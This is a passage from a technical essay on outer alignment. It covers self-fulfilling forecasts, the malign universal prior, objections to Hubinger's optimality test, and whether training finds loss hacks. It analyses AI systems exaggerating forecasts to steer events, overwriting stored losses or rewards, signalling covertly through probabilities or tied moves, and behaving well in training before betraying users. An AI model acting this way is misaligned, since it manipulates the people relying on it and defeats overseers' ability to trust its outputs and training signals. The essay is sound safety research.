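| 60% | 60% | 0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 |
| 97% | 93.6% | 0.252 |

The optimal forecast is about 97%. It exaggerates the danger and makes a run far more likely than if the newspaper had announced 10%.

A little calculus explains why exaggeration pays. At an honest forecast, a slight change in $p$ costs almost nothing in accuracy, because honesty is the best response to any fixed probability. But the change also moves the actual probability. At a fixed point, the slope of the expected log loss is

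$$-f'(p)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The slope of the loss is zero only if a small change in the forecast has no effect on the world, or if the forecast is exactly 50%. At 90% the slope is about −1.4, so the forecaster can reduce its loss by announcing a higher probability.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem can arise with any strictly proper scoring rule, not just the log loss. Given such a rule and any honest forecast that avoids probabilities of 0 and 1, they construct a world in which that forecast is the only fixed point but a dishonest one scores better. This can happen even when a change in the forecast always produces a smaller change in the probability. They also show that if we draw $f$ at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability that such an honest forecast is optimal is zero.

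Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 74% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The honest forecast is 80%, since 74% plus a fifth of 30% is 80%. Under squared error, the optimal forecast is 90%, although the actual chance is then only 82%. The forecast is off by eight percentage points, for a fairly small reduction in expected loss from 0.160 to 0.154.

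Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes in 948 randomly generated toy worlds with a linear $f$. The straight-line distance between the optimal forecast's five probabilities and the actual ones averaged 0.100. Nobody knows how strongly a real forecaster would influence real events, but the possible error is small when that influence is weak, because their upper bound on the error is proportional to the maximum slope of $f$.

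A better scoring rule helps only in special cases. For questions with two possible answers, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that keep the error as small as the designer likes, if the designer knows a limit on the forecaster's influence. These rules have to weight errors near some probabilities exponentially more than errors near others, so a forecaster trained on one might be much worse at predicting events with a probability near one half than events with a probability near two thirds. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also studies yes-or-no questions, in a model that allows audits, and finds a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate.

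Even under a scoring rule that guaranteed near-perfect honesty, the forecaster would still prefer some honest forecasts to others. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an honest forecast lying between other honest forecasts never scores best. In the newspaper example, this rules out 60% and leaves 10% and 90%. Those two score equally under the log loss, but a different rule could give either one the better score.

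### Stable forecasts

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two things "optimal" could mean here. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the world that results from using that model. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have lower loss on the world that results from using the first. In the coin example, the 90% forecast is optimal and the 80% forecast is stable.

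Stable forecasts are the honest ones. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for strictly proper scoring rules, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point. One way to look for such a forecast is to hold the world fixed, find the best forecast for it, let the world react, and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the corresponding procedure for general models converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the world doesn't react too sharply. Which fixed point a forecaster reaches then depends on where it started, and not on which one has the lowest loss. (Whether ordinary gradient descent behaves like this is a separate question about training.)

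In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who read a forecast may act in ways that make it false. Two papers from 1954 used fixed-point theorems to show that accurate forecasts can exist. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that an algorithm can always find forecasts that match the outcomes on average, even if a tiny change in the forecast greatly changes the outcome, though the forecaster may have to choose the forecast partly at random.

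But forecasts like these can be useless. Perdomo constructs cases in which they pass every check of this kind but explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest loss of any model under consideration. The forecaster who correctly says 50% every week has a mild version of this problem. Perdomo treats it as a missed opportunity, because a forecaster willing to steer events could do better, whereas Oesterheld and Hudson consider that steering the danger. They agree about the mathematics but differ over whether we should want a forecaster that gets the lowest possible loss.

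Suppose the forecaster instead predicts what would happen under each action we might take. This accounts for our reaction to the forecast, but the forecaster can still influence which action we choose. Hudson repeats an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, in which a decision-maker wants an outcome that has a 50% chance under action A and a 25% chance under action B. If the forecaster reports both probabilities accurately, the decision-maker picks A, and the expected log loss is 0.693. If it reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the decision-maker picks B, and the expected loss is only 0.562. The false forecast for A is never tested, because A is never taken.

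Hudson's solution is to score two forecasters by how much better each does than the other. Moving to a more predictable action would improve both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains from it. He proves that if both know the true probabilities, and the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action, the decision-maker takes the action they really prefer in every equilibrium. Another approach is a counterfactual oracle, which forecasts what would have happened if nobody had read its answer.

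### Do language models do this?

There is little direct evidence on whether language models choose forecasts because the forecasts will come true. Recent studies use "self-fulfilling" to mean something else. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. More text about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, and more text about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. In this study, people's predictions about AI came true because the models learned from them, not because the models chose predictions to reduce their loss.

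*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) comes closer, because it tested models' forecasts of their own behaviour. The forecasts' correlation with what the models did was only 0.04, or 0.24 when the models could see the exact test items. Fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour improved some narrow forecasts, but it also changed the behaviour it was forecasting. That is a performative effect, though the study doesn't show that the model exploited it.

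Such effects could also make a forecaster look better in testing than it is. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers an app whose predictions influence both its current users and the wider population. In the worst case, the current users make the predictions come true while everybody else makes them false. A designer who tested the predictions only on current users would conclude that the model was accurate.

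### The malign universal prior

The third worry about prediction is how an ideal predictor would generalise from the data it has seen, rather than whether it would influence the questions or the answers.

Suppose the data so far is 010101. One computer program alternates 0 and 1 forever. Another alternates for a million digits and then prints only 1s. Both fit the data, so a predictor needs another reason to favour one. The universal prior favours short programs by giving a program of $n$ bits a weight of $2^{-n}$. Solomonoff induction predicts the next digit by a weighted vote of all the programs that have matched the data so far. Like AIXI, which weights possible environments in much the same way, it is an idealisation, and theorists often use it as a model of perfect learning.

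Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued that this ideal predictor might be dangerous. Some short programs simulate entire universes, because simple laws of physics can produce a long and complicated history. Intelligent beings might evolve in one of these universes and realise that somebody elsewhere is using the universal prior to make important decisions. They could arrange for their universe to output exactly the data that the predictor has seen so far, which would earn their program a share of the vote. They could then change the output when a false prediction would be most useful to them. If beings like these control enough of the vote, the universal prior is "malign".

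Suppose only two programs fit the data so far, an honest one that is 1,000 bits long and a malign one that is 990 bits long. The malign program has 1,024 times as much weight, so it gets 99.9% of the vote. The first time it departs from the truth, the predictor gives the right answer a probability of 1/1,025, for a loss of about 6.9 nats. The malign program then no longer fits the data, so the predictor permanently discards it.

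One such failure hardly affects the predictor's average loss over a long run. However many malign programs we add, the total loss can't exceed $1000 \ln 2$, or about 693 nats, because the honest program starts with a weight of $2^{-1000}$ and keeps it. But a single false prediction could do a lot of harm if, say, engineers are asking whether a reactor design is safe.

In his overview of eleven proposals for safe AI, Hubinger used this argument against two. STEM AI would train a model only on problems in science and engineering, and microscope AI would train a predictor so people could study what it learned. Both rely on prediction, and Hubinger took optimal prediction to mean Bayesian inference on the universal prior. He concluded that both were probably misaligned even at their optimum.

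Finnveden disagrees. He first points out that imitating a person amounts to predicting what they will do and then doing it. If optimal prediction is misaligned, so is optimal imitation, yet Hubinger thought that a proposal based on imitation was probably fine.

He then argues that inference on a universal prior isn't perfect prediction. There are many universal priors, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and some will predict the data the model encounters better than others. A prior that sacrifices accuracy to gain power makes at least one wrong prediction, so it isn't the best. A model that answers every science question correctly can't manipulate anyone, since any change to its answers would make one of them incorrect.

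If this is right, the danger comes from predictors that look perfect but aren't. The beings in the malign program predict everything correctly in training and testing, then betray the user in deployment. Finnveden therefore classes the malign prior as an inner alignment problem, like a trained model that behaves well only until its designers rely on it. Shah agrees, for a simpler reason. With infinite data, Solomonoff induction isn't malign in this sense, whichever language we use to measure the programs. The worry is that malign programs might take control after a finite amount of data, which would make the infinite limit irrelevant.

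The argument works best for questions whose answers the predictor can't affect, such as how a protein folds. For the bank, no right answer exists independently of the forecast. Finnveden recognises this and considers two cases. If one forecast has the lowest loss, the optimal policy can't do anything *additional* that is malign. If several forecasts tie, we have to check every combination of them. But the first case isn't very reassuring, because the newspaper's AI has a unique optimal forecast and that forecast probably causes a bank run.

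A commenter on the essay objected that Finnveden tacitly assumes we aren't living in a simulation. Suppose a predictor on the real Earth thinks it is probably in a simulation. It will then predict whatever it expects the simulators to show it next, so its beliefs about imagined simulators will influence real decisions. Finnveden wants an optimal predictor that isn't in a simulation to act as if it isn't. The commenter replied that no predictor could tell whether it was in one, so it would have to assume the answer, and that an AI built to assume something that might be false seems defective.

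Finnveden answers that only simulators who intervene matter. With infinite representative data, a predictor would eventually see them intervene and could then distinguish their world from one without interference. If our world were a simulation run by malign beings, an AI that predicted their interventions would just be predicting accurately. He concedes that nobody can collect such data and that much of this disagreement is about definitions. The commenter mostly accepts his usage but maintains that it rules out malign priors only if the real world isn't a simulation.

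Another commenter doubted that "prediction" names a definite optimisation problem. Minimising expected loss requires a probability distribution over the data, and choosing one means choosing a prior. We could instead use the data that the model will meet in deployment. The claim that perfect prediction is safe then becomes roughly true, but predicting that data well enough is the whole inner alignment problem. If designers could do it, they could foresee which models would later betray them and penalise those models during training. And once the real future determines which policy is optimal, self-fulfilling forecasts can be optimal again.

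## Is there any loss function whose optimal policies are all safe?

Hubinger proposed his test partly to argue that the loss function used in imitative amplification passes it. In this training scheme, a person answers questions with the model's help, and the loss measures how far the model's own answer is from the person's. A model that matches the person perfectly behaves like a person who can consult someone who can consult someone else, and so on without end. Researchers call this imaginary tree of people HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

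Hubinger argues that we know what the optimum of this loss looks like, which is a tree of people. If those people follow sensible instructions, such as not running unknown computer programs, he thinks there is a strong case that the tree is trying to do what we want. He couldn't make that case for two alternatives. One rewards the model when a person approves of its answer, so its optimum contains models that look for whatever earns approval. The other has two models debate in front of a human judge, and nobody knows what perfect play looks like when the moves can be any text.

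Some commenters doubted that the tree would be safe. One pointed out that human society, which is also a group of people, often does things that no intelligent individual would. Another worry was that a misleading argument or a threat could corrupt one person in the tree, who would pass it on to the others. The tree would be trivially safe if its members answered only arithmetic questions, so calling it aligned means little unless we also say how capable it has to be. Hubinger agreed, and said that a carefully instructed tree was more likely to be too weak to compete than to be misaligned.

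Other commenters objected to the test itself. Their arguments apply to a digit classifier as much as to a tree of people.

### 1. A model with the same outputs could also hack the computer

A commenter called Ofer argued that no loss function can pass the test, unless it has no optimal model at all. Take any model $M$ that performs optimally. Now build $M'$, which is identical except that it starts by hacking the operating system. (Ofer's other example is a "mind crime", which usually means simulating beings that suffer.) $M'$ gives the same answer as $M$ to every input, so

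$$L(M') = L(M) = \ell^*$$

and $M'$ is optimal too. But it isn't trying to do what we want, so the loss fails.

Unlike the tampering agent in the sorting office, $M'$ gains nothing from its hack. The argument therefore only requires a loss that ignores everything the model does besides answering, and doesn't depend on a discount rate or a badly protected memory location. Because $M'$ gains nothing, the argument also gives no reason to expect training to favour $M'$ over $M$.

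The exception for losses with no optimal model covers some ordinary cases. Neural classifiers usually calculate probabilities with a formula that can approach 1 but never reach it. If every picture has exactly one right label, such a network can always reduce its cross-entropy further, so no network is optimal. The claim that all optimal models are aligned is then true only because there are none, so a designer would learn nothing from it.

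Ofer later added that the argument may fail if the loss depends on anything other than the model's output, such as a regularisation term, which is an extra penalty on the model itself, often on the size of its adjustable numbers. Suppose the penalty is instead a billionth of a nat for each operation the model performs. If $M$ uses a million operations per picture and $M'$ uses another thousand for the hack, the penalty is 0.001 nats for $M$ and 0.001001 for $M'$. $M'$ now has a slightly higher loss than $M$, so it isn't optimal.

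A penalty like this removes hacks that serve no purpose, but not a hack that reduces the loss by more than the penalty it adds, which here is only a millionth of a nat. It also favours programs that take few steps, and the program that gets the right answers in the fewest steps isn't guaranteed to be harmless. The malign universal prior raises the same worry about short programs. Still, the caveat limits Ofer's proof to losses that depend only on outputs.

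Hubinger's formula has a different problem with $M'$. It treats a model as a function from inputs to outputs, and $M$ and $M'$ are the same function, so it can't classify one as aligned and the other as misaligned. When another commenter asked whether the loss could depend on anything besides a model's input and output behaviour, Hubinger replied that he would include all possible input and output channels in the function.

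To see what this changes, write the model's full output as

$$M(x) = (y, z)$$

where $y$ is the label and $z$ is everything else the model does to the world. $M$ and $M'$ now differ in $z$, so we can say that one is aligned and the other isn't. But if the loss still depends only on $y$, they tie exactly as before. The reply makes the test well defined without helping any ordinary loss to pass it.

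A loss that depended on $z$ could break the tie, but the designer would then have to decide how to score every possible side effect, from a warm processor to a hacked operating system. A rule such as "no side effects" would prohibit running the classifier at all, since any computation heats the processor. The recorded loss also depends on $z$ even if the designer doesn't want it to, because a model's side effects could include overwriting that number.

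### 2. A security hole counts as part of the loss

Another commenter asked whether outer alignment could apply to the whole training process, and whether it would be an outer alignment failure if a model hacked its loss by exploiting a security hole in the hardware or software. Hubinger said such a hack would be an outer alignment failure, because he regards the ways a loss function can be hacked as part of its specification. But he wouldn't describe an entire training process as outer aligned. He uses "outer" for the loss function and the environment, and "inner" for the architecture, the optimisation procedure and the kinds of solution they tend to find.

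Hubinger's answer has an odd consequence for ordinary losses. If two sorting offices run the same cross-entropy code, but one office's computer is secure and the other's has a security flaw in its operating system, the offices have different loss functions. A software update could therefore change an office's loss function even if nobody edited the code that calculates the loss.

Designers usually check a loss by reading the formula and thinking of policies that would exploit it. If security holes are part of the loss, they also have to inspect the operating system, the memory chips and the locks on the server room. Checking for known holes is not enough, because the test covers every possible model, including one that exploits a hole nobody has discovered.

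Suppose the office stores its loss as a 32-bit floating-point number, a common format in machine learning. The lowest finite value in this format is about −3.4 × 10³⁸, while cross-entropy can't go below 0. A program that overwrites the loss with that value therefore gets a lower loss than a perfect reader. If the office instead counted mistakes in a format with no negative numbers, the program and the perfect reader would tie at 0, so the program would still be an optimal policy. The optimal policies for an ordinary loss could all be safe only if no model under consideration could overwrite the stored number.

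One way to make all the optimal policies safe is to consider fewer models. A commenter suggested that a loss should be outer aligned only with respect to some class of models. Hubinger agreed, and explained that he had used the class of all functions, which is "obviously too large" but makes the definition fully general. If the models in the class only return a label, they can't overwrite the loss. But someone then has to show that the program in the office belongs to this class, and that depends on how the office built and secured its computer, not on the cross-entropy formula.

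Hubinger's answer is reasonable for predicting what a very capable model would do, since such a model will interact with the actual computer. It is less helpful for comparing formulas. A designer choosing between cross-entropy and squared error wants to know which is better for reading digits, but both fail for the same reason on the same computer.

### 3. Tic-tac-toe fails too

Another objection comes from the discussion under *will capabilities generalise more*, an essay about whether AI systems' abilities will extend to new situations further than their alignment does. One commenter complained that loss functions don't capture what we really want. Alex Turner asked what it would mean for a loss function to do that. A reply offered tic-tac-toe as a simple example.

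The player with X gets a reward of +1 when the game ends with a win for X, −1 when it ends with a win for O, and 0 on every other turn, including a draw. The designer wants X to win in as few turns as possible. (The reward encourages speed only if there is discounting. With a discount rate of 0.9 for each of X's moves, a win on the third move is worth 0.81 and a win on the fifth about 0.66. Without discounting, both are worth 1.)

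Turner accepted this for an abstract game but not for one played on a real computer, where a program could set its reward to +1 or show itself a winning position over and over. Both policies can be optimal for the reward, but neither plays tic-tac-toe in any ordinary sense. The reward is therefore not outer aligned by Hubinger's definition.

Suppose the opponent is so weak that X wins every game on the third move, and a new game begins immediately. With a discount rate of 0.9, honest play is worth

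$$\frac{0.9^2}{1-0.9^3} \approx 3.0$$

If the reward code reads the same screen as the program, a program that displays a won game at every step gets a total reward of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Honest play gets 0 against a perfect opponent because no strategy can force a win.

Turner gives another example, a program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe throughout training and then kills everyone in deployment. This program may not be optimal, because Hubinger's later clarification also requires optimal performance in deployment, and a program that stopped playing to attack people might lose reward. A program that attacked people while continuing to win its games would be optimal, but it would be another version of Ofer's $M'$.

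Turner thinks the result shows that the test is flawed, because by its standard nobody has solved alignment for tic-tac-toe, yet this causes no trouble in practice. He sees reward as a signal that changes a program during training, and he thinks it doesn't have to express what we want.

A defender of the test could accept that the reward fails it. The test is about perfect optimisation, and existing tic-tac-toe programs may be harmless only because they are weak. A commenter on Hubinger's clarification made a similar point about chess: a weak robot trying to beat you will concentrate on making good moves, but a stronger one might work out how to drug your tea. The commenter asked whether an aligned objective has to be safe however powerful the agent becomes, or only with the abilities and opportunities it will really have.

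Hubinger responded by defining an aligned objective the same way as an outer aligned one, in terms of optimal models, which assumes unlimited ability. Someone pointed out in another comment that this made his definitions circular. A loss was outer aligned if its optimal models were "intent aligned", and a model was intent aligned if its objective was outer aligned. He then changed the second definition so that a model is intent aligned if the optimal policy for the objective it appears to pursue never does anything we would judge to be bad.

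The tic-tac-toe example shows that the test can't distinguish good rewards from bad ones, which a designer needs to do. If a designer mixed up the signs and rewarded X for losing, that reward would also fail the test, and for a tampering program it would be exactly as good as the correct one. The example doesn't show that the test gives a false answer about perfect optimisers.

### 4. Memorised answers and undefined rewards

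Richard Ngo asked what distribution the "infinite data" in Hubinger's clarification was supposed to come from. A footnote in the clarification requires optimal loss on every data point the model ever encounters, which Ngo assumed must mean every data point it *could* encounter. Otherwise a model could pass by memorising answers, since it will only ever encounter a finite number of inputs.

Hubinger required only that the model give the optimal answer to every input it actually receives at any time. He didn't need the stronger condition that it do so for every input it could encounter, which is harder to define because it involves situations that never happen.

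Suppose a digit classifier trains on 60,000 pictures and then reads a million envelopes before being retired. A lookup table with at most 1,060,000 entries can have optimal loss on all those pictures. It could return anything for the rest of the $256^{9216}$ possible pictures without affecting its loss, because it never receives them. This table does better than one that memorised only the training pictures, but only because its author knew in advance which envelopes people would send.

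Another commenter said Hubinger hadn't answered Ngo's point. A model can always get a perfect loss by memorising the answers for a finite dataset, and intuitively such a model doesn't seem to be trying to do what we want. If memorisers never count as aligned, every loss has a misaligned optimal model, and outer alignment is impossible.

A memoriser that only returns labels seems harmless, since it gives the right answer every time anyone asks. It is hard to say whether it is "trying" to read digits. Hubinger defines the objective a model appears to pursue as the one that would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Applied only to the million envelopes, this method would find that the table reads digits as well as an honest classifier does. If the table could also be tested on new pictures, the method might find a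 stranger objective, such as reading certain pictures and rejecting all others. One commenter complained that it was far from clear what "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning would be.

Memorisation becomes more worrying when a model can influence its own inputs. A model that arranged to receive only pictures in its table would give the optimal answer to every input it received. This is Shah's example of a predictor that feeds itself easy questions, and Hubinger's condition doesn't exclude it. Requiring good answers to all possible inputs would exclude the table, but the designer would first have to specify which inputs are possible and the right answer to each.

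The missing distribution is harder to ignore in reinforcement learning, where the footnote relies on the Markov decision process the agent actually experiences. A commenter asked whether this included deployment, and how there could be one such process when the world keeps changing. Hubinger said it did include deployment. He didn't think change was a serious problem, because a detailed enough description of the state can include whatever is changing. But he conceded that the original reward function might not be well defined over the whole world, and that outer alignment then starts to break down as a concept.

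In tic-tac-toe, for example, the rules assign a reward to each of the 5,478 positions that can occur in a game, but not to a room where the opponent has gone home or where someone has taped a photograph of a won game over the camera. The intended reward is therefore undefined in these cases, although there is still a recorded reward because the computer always has some number in memory. A designer who applies Hubinger's test to the intended reward will find it undefined in most of the situations a powerful agent could bring about, but applying the test to the recorded reward will show that tampering is optimal.

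In slides for a university course, Knox says that precise definitions of the alignment terms couldn't be found, and offers his own. He defines outer alignment as meaning that the problem given to an AI optimiser is aligned. The slides also show how a reward can depend on assumptions about the world. An agent on a grid gets 0 for each step towards a goal and −1 for any other step, so the best total is 0. Knox calls this reward misaligned, and asks what happens if someone moves the goal or if the designer was wrong about which steps lead to it. If the old route still earns the most reward, an optimal agent will walk to the wrong place without hacking anything. A designer who considered only the original grid wouldn't notice the problem.

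### Defining the optimum one answer at a time

Finnveden tries to avoid these problems by changing the definition of optimal performance. His optimal model is one that correctly predicts every word it is asked to predict, rather than one that minimises total loss over the history of the world. A loss is outer aligned if no model can do this while working against humans.

In Finnveden's GPT-3 example, the string that drives the researchers mad might reduce the total loss. But a model that writes it isn't optimal by his definition, because the string contains wrong predictions and easy questions later don't make up for them. A classifier that deliberately misreads one envelope to get clearer handwriting on the next isn't optimal either.

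The digit classifier passes if each picture has one right label and we look only at the labels, because any change to its answers would introduce an error. Whether its probabilities can vary depends on the loss. Under cross-entropy, the optimal model has to put all its probability on the right label. If the loss depended only on which label had the highest probability, a model could give the right label a probability of 0.6 or 0.9 without increasing the loss. It could then alternate between the two to send a message to another program while still labeling every picture correctly.

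Finnveden also acknowledges that his definition places no constraints on side channels, so a loss would fail if a model could answer every question perfectly and take over the world by some other route. He therefore ignores side channels when defining outer alignment at optimum. This removes Ofer's $M'$, because nothing is left to distinguish it from $M$. It also removes the security-hole problem from the definition, but an office that used this test would still have to find out whether its classifier could reach the memory location.

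Hubinger's definition describes the danger better because it includes everything a model can do, but almost every loss fails it. Finnveden's definition distinguishes good loss formulas from bad ones, but it only covers the official output and doesn't resolve the problem of self-fulfilling forecasts.

Finnveden's definition is also much better suited to prediction than to reinforcement learning. He thinks a robot trained with rewards would have an incentive to control its future challenges, and that a definition of optimal behaviour for it should reflect this. A tic-tac-toe agent that collects reward over many games could similarly have an incentive to find weaker opponents.

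We could instead score each move separately and call a player optimal if it always picks a best move. This removes the incentive to choose opponents, but it doesn't determine every move the way a correct label determines an answer. All nine opening moves in tic-tac-toe lead to a draw with perfect play, so against a perfect opponent the agent can choose any of them without losing reward. The choice could carry about 3.2 bits of information per game. This is hardly dangerous in tic-tac-toe, but in a task with many equally good actions, two optimal policies could have very different effects on the world.

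### Shah's objection to calling this alignment

Shah agrees that some systems are safe in the way Finnveden describes, but he wouldn't call them aligned. A system with no unsafe action available can't do any harm, even if it is completely deceptive and wants to kill as many people as possible. Shah thinks that whether a system is aligned shouldn't depend on whether an unsafe action exists.

Shah illustrates this with an image classifier. Suppose Finnveden says its loss is outer aligned at optimum. Shah asks whether the loss would still be outer aligned if we swapped the labels for dogs and cats, and whether it would be if humans were labeled as gorillas. If both answers are yes, he thinks the concept is meaningless here, because it has nothing to do with whether the classifier does what we want. If both are no, the original loss fails too, since we could presumably improve its categories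 as well. If the answers differ, he doesn't know what "outer aligned" means.

Finnveden answers that the bad classifier is aligned but performs less well than a good one, though he has some sympathy for the view that talking about such a system's alignment makes no sense. His answer fits his definition, which depends on whether an optimal model could work against us. It fits Hubinger's wording less well, because a classifier with swapped labels is hard to describe as trying to do what its designer wants, even though it isn't plotting against anyone.

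Shah then questions the assumption that no unsafe action exists. An image classifier has side channels, and in principle even its labels could exploit the butterfly effect. To call it safe, we have to choose an abstract model in which it acts only through one harmless channel. That guarantee holds for the real classifier only if the abstract model is accurate.

After Finnveden explained his definition, Shah restated the argument as a claim about myopia, since a loss that scores each answer separately does not reward the optimal policy for long-term consequences. He was more comfortable calling such a loss aligned at optimum if it also encouraged the system to do its intended job, which a loss with swapped labels would not. But he doubted that the approach would work more generally, because the system is safe only as long as its loss is myopic.

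Shah expects that some suitable set-ups exist, perhaps combining a myopic loss with training in a simulated world. He doesn't think myopia would be enough for an AI that has to do important science, because such an AI would probably need to think for a long time before answering. He also suspects that these set-ups give up many of the benefits of a more capable system, though he says he is quite unsure.

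### Judging the feedback instead of the optimum

*All of Ofer's Comments + Replies* includes an exchange in which Ofer and Shah discuss another definition, which classifies failures after they happen and doesn't refer to optimal policies. A failure is outer misalignment if the feedback on the actual training data was bad. It is inner misalignment if the feedback was good but the program generalised poorly and behaved badly.

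Under this definition, the existence of Ofer's $M'$ no longer counts against every loss. $M'$ is one of many programs that training might produce, and we would classify its failure only if training produced it. The definition can also distinguish the correct tic-tac-toe reward from one with its signs reversed, since a reward of +1 for losing is bad feedback. If a classifier overwrites its loss during training, the training procedure receives a 0 that doesn't reflect the classifier's performance, so the feedback is bad. If the classifier starts tampering only after training ends, the feedback was good and the failure is inner misalignment.

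Some systems continue to learn while people use them, so training has no obvious end. Shah suggests choosing a moment and treating all earlier inputs that changed the system as training data and all later ones as test data. If the system causes a catastrophe, the moment to choose is when it begins to carry out its plan.

Ofer describes a case in which every test input is identical to one from training and all the feedback was good, but the program still behaves badly. Under the definition, this is a failure of generalisation, although none of the inputs are new. Shah accepts that the name would be misleading, but says that the definition still applies and that he doesn't expect the case to arise. A program that behaves differently because of something outside its official input, such as the computer's clock, might come close to it.

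The definition lacks the main advantage of Hubinger's test, which was that a designer could apply it before building anything. The definition depends on whether the feedback on the actual training data was good, and nobody can know that until the data exists. A designer can still check a sample of labels or replay some games, and might catch a reversed sign.

The table applies each definition to a digit classifier with correct labels and to the original tic-tac-toe reward. Both run on an ordinary computer that a sufficiently capable program could hack.

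| Definition | Digit classifier | Tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|
| Every optimal model is aligned, and the loss depends only on official outputs | Fails: a model can label every picture correctly and also hack the operating system | Fails: a model can play perfectly and also hack the operating system |
| Every optimal model is aligned, counting all channels and using the recorded score | Fails: a model can overwrite the stored loss | Fails: a model can set the reward to +1 or replay a won game |
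| Hubinger's footnote: optimal on everything the model actually encounters, ignoring side channels | Unclear: a lookup table is optimal, but may not be "trying" to read digits | Unclear: the intended reward has no value outside the game |
| Finnveden: correct on every question, ignoring side channels | Passes under cross-entropy | Doesn't directly apply; a version that scores each move passes, but leaves ties between equally good moves |
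| Shah: ask whether an unsafe action exists | Safe if labels are its only possible actions, but not "aligned" | Safe if moves are its only possible actions, but not "aligned" |
| Judge the feedback on the actual training data | No outer misalignment if the recorded losses match the correct labels | No outer misalignment if the recorded rewards match the results of the games |

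## Does training find the policies that hack the loss?

A loss can have a degenerate optimum that no trained model ever reaches, because training starts from some network and changes it a little at a time. The result depends on the starting point and on which small changes reduce the loss along the way.

### What a training step responds to

The digit classifier learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the network's adjustable numbers (its "weights") a little in the direction that reduces the loss. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\alpha$ for the size of the step, the update is

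$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla \ell(\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell(\theta)$ describes only how the loss changes very close to the current weights. Some distant setting of the weights might hack the computer and bring the loss to zero, but that has no effect on the gradient step.

If a program overwrote the digit classifier's recorded loss with 0, the graph on the designer's screen would improve, but the weights would change exactly as before. The training code updates the weights using the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the network's raw scores, which it calculates from the network's output and the human label, not from the recorded loss. For example, when the network gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the slope for that label's score is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. To influence its own training, the program would have to alter the labels or the code.

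In reinforcement learning the stored number does matter, because the training code multiplies by it. In a simple method called REINFORCE, the update after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R-b)\,\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $R$ is the stored reward and $b$ is the reward the agent usually gets. Actions that earn more than usual become more likely. A tampered $R$ changes the weights, but only if the agent has actually taken the actions that tamper with it.

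The sorting-office agent needed five steps to break into the memory location. If an untrained agent takes each of these steps by chance one time in a thousand, it completes the break-in once in $10^{15}$ attempts. A billion attempts would therefore give it a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. Each step it spends on a partial break-in also earns 0 instead of about 0.9, so training makes those steps even rarer.

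A larger reward wouldn't make training more likely to find the break-in. If the memory location could hold $10^{16}$, each break-in attempt would add 10 to the reward on average, more than the 4.5 from doing the intended task for five steps. An agent that could calculate this average over all possible runs would choose to attempt the break-in. But training averages only over runs that happened, and almost certainly none of them includes the break-in.

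Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning converges to an optimal policy, but they typically require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. Alex Turner points out that a real agent would soon destroy itself if it tried everything even once.

A commenter on one of Turner's essays adds that the physical machinery behind a loss matters most when the loss depends on the results of an agent's actions. If a model learns by imitating examples, gradient descent doesn't favour interfering with that machinery. But the commenter allows that a program that grabs computers by any means may end up running on more of them, whatever loss the training code calculates.

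### Ten easy questions

In his exchange with Shah, Finnveden used a thought experiment to argue that supervised training wouldn't teach a predictor to choose its own questions. Suppose the digit classifier sees a 7. If it answers X, the label for unreadable pictures, the training software shows it ten easy pictures next. If it answers 7, the next ten pictures are harder. The table gives some possible losses.

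| Answer | Loss on this picture | Loss on the next ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 0.1 | 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 | 3.1 |
| X | 0.5 | 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 | 1.5 |

The policy with the lowest total loss answers X. If the classifier answers X with probability $q$, its expected loss on this picture is $0.1 + 0.4q$ and its expected total loss is $3.1 - 1.6q$. Raising $q$ would reduce the total, but gradient descent lowers $q$ because it reduces the loss on each picture separately. The training code treats the next ten pictures as fixed inputs, so the gradient omits the earlier answer's effect on them.

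Finnveden allowed for a small effect in the other direction. Easy pictures can produce smaller gradients, so a network that had just answered X might change more slowly and keep answering X a little longer. He expected this effect to disappear with enough data. He also imagined a label Y that is correct but leads to ten hard questions. He didn't think the model would learn to avoid Y, though he wasn't sure whether training would settle on Y or remain unstable.

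Shah was inclined to agree about plain gradient descent, but said he wouldn't be surprised if this was totally wrong, because the example breaks the usual assumptions of machine learning. He thought an outer loop could reverse the result. Designers often train several copies of a model with different hyperparameters (settings such as the step size $\alpha$, which gradient descent doesn't adjust) and keep the copy that does best. Over these eleven pictures, the average loss is 0.28 for a copy that answers 7 and 0.14 for a copy that answers X. The outer loop therefore keeps the copy that answers X, although every step of gradient descent pushed against that answer. Shah said the outcome would depend on how often the tuning happens and which hyperparameters it can change.

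### Testing an outer loop

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this kind of outer loop in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learning algorithm wouldn't tend to learn that behaviour even with plenty of capacity and experience. In the label X example, the incentive is present but hidden under gradient descent.

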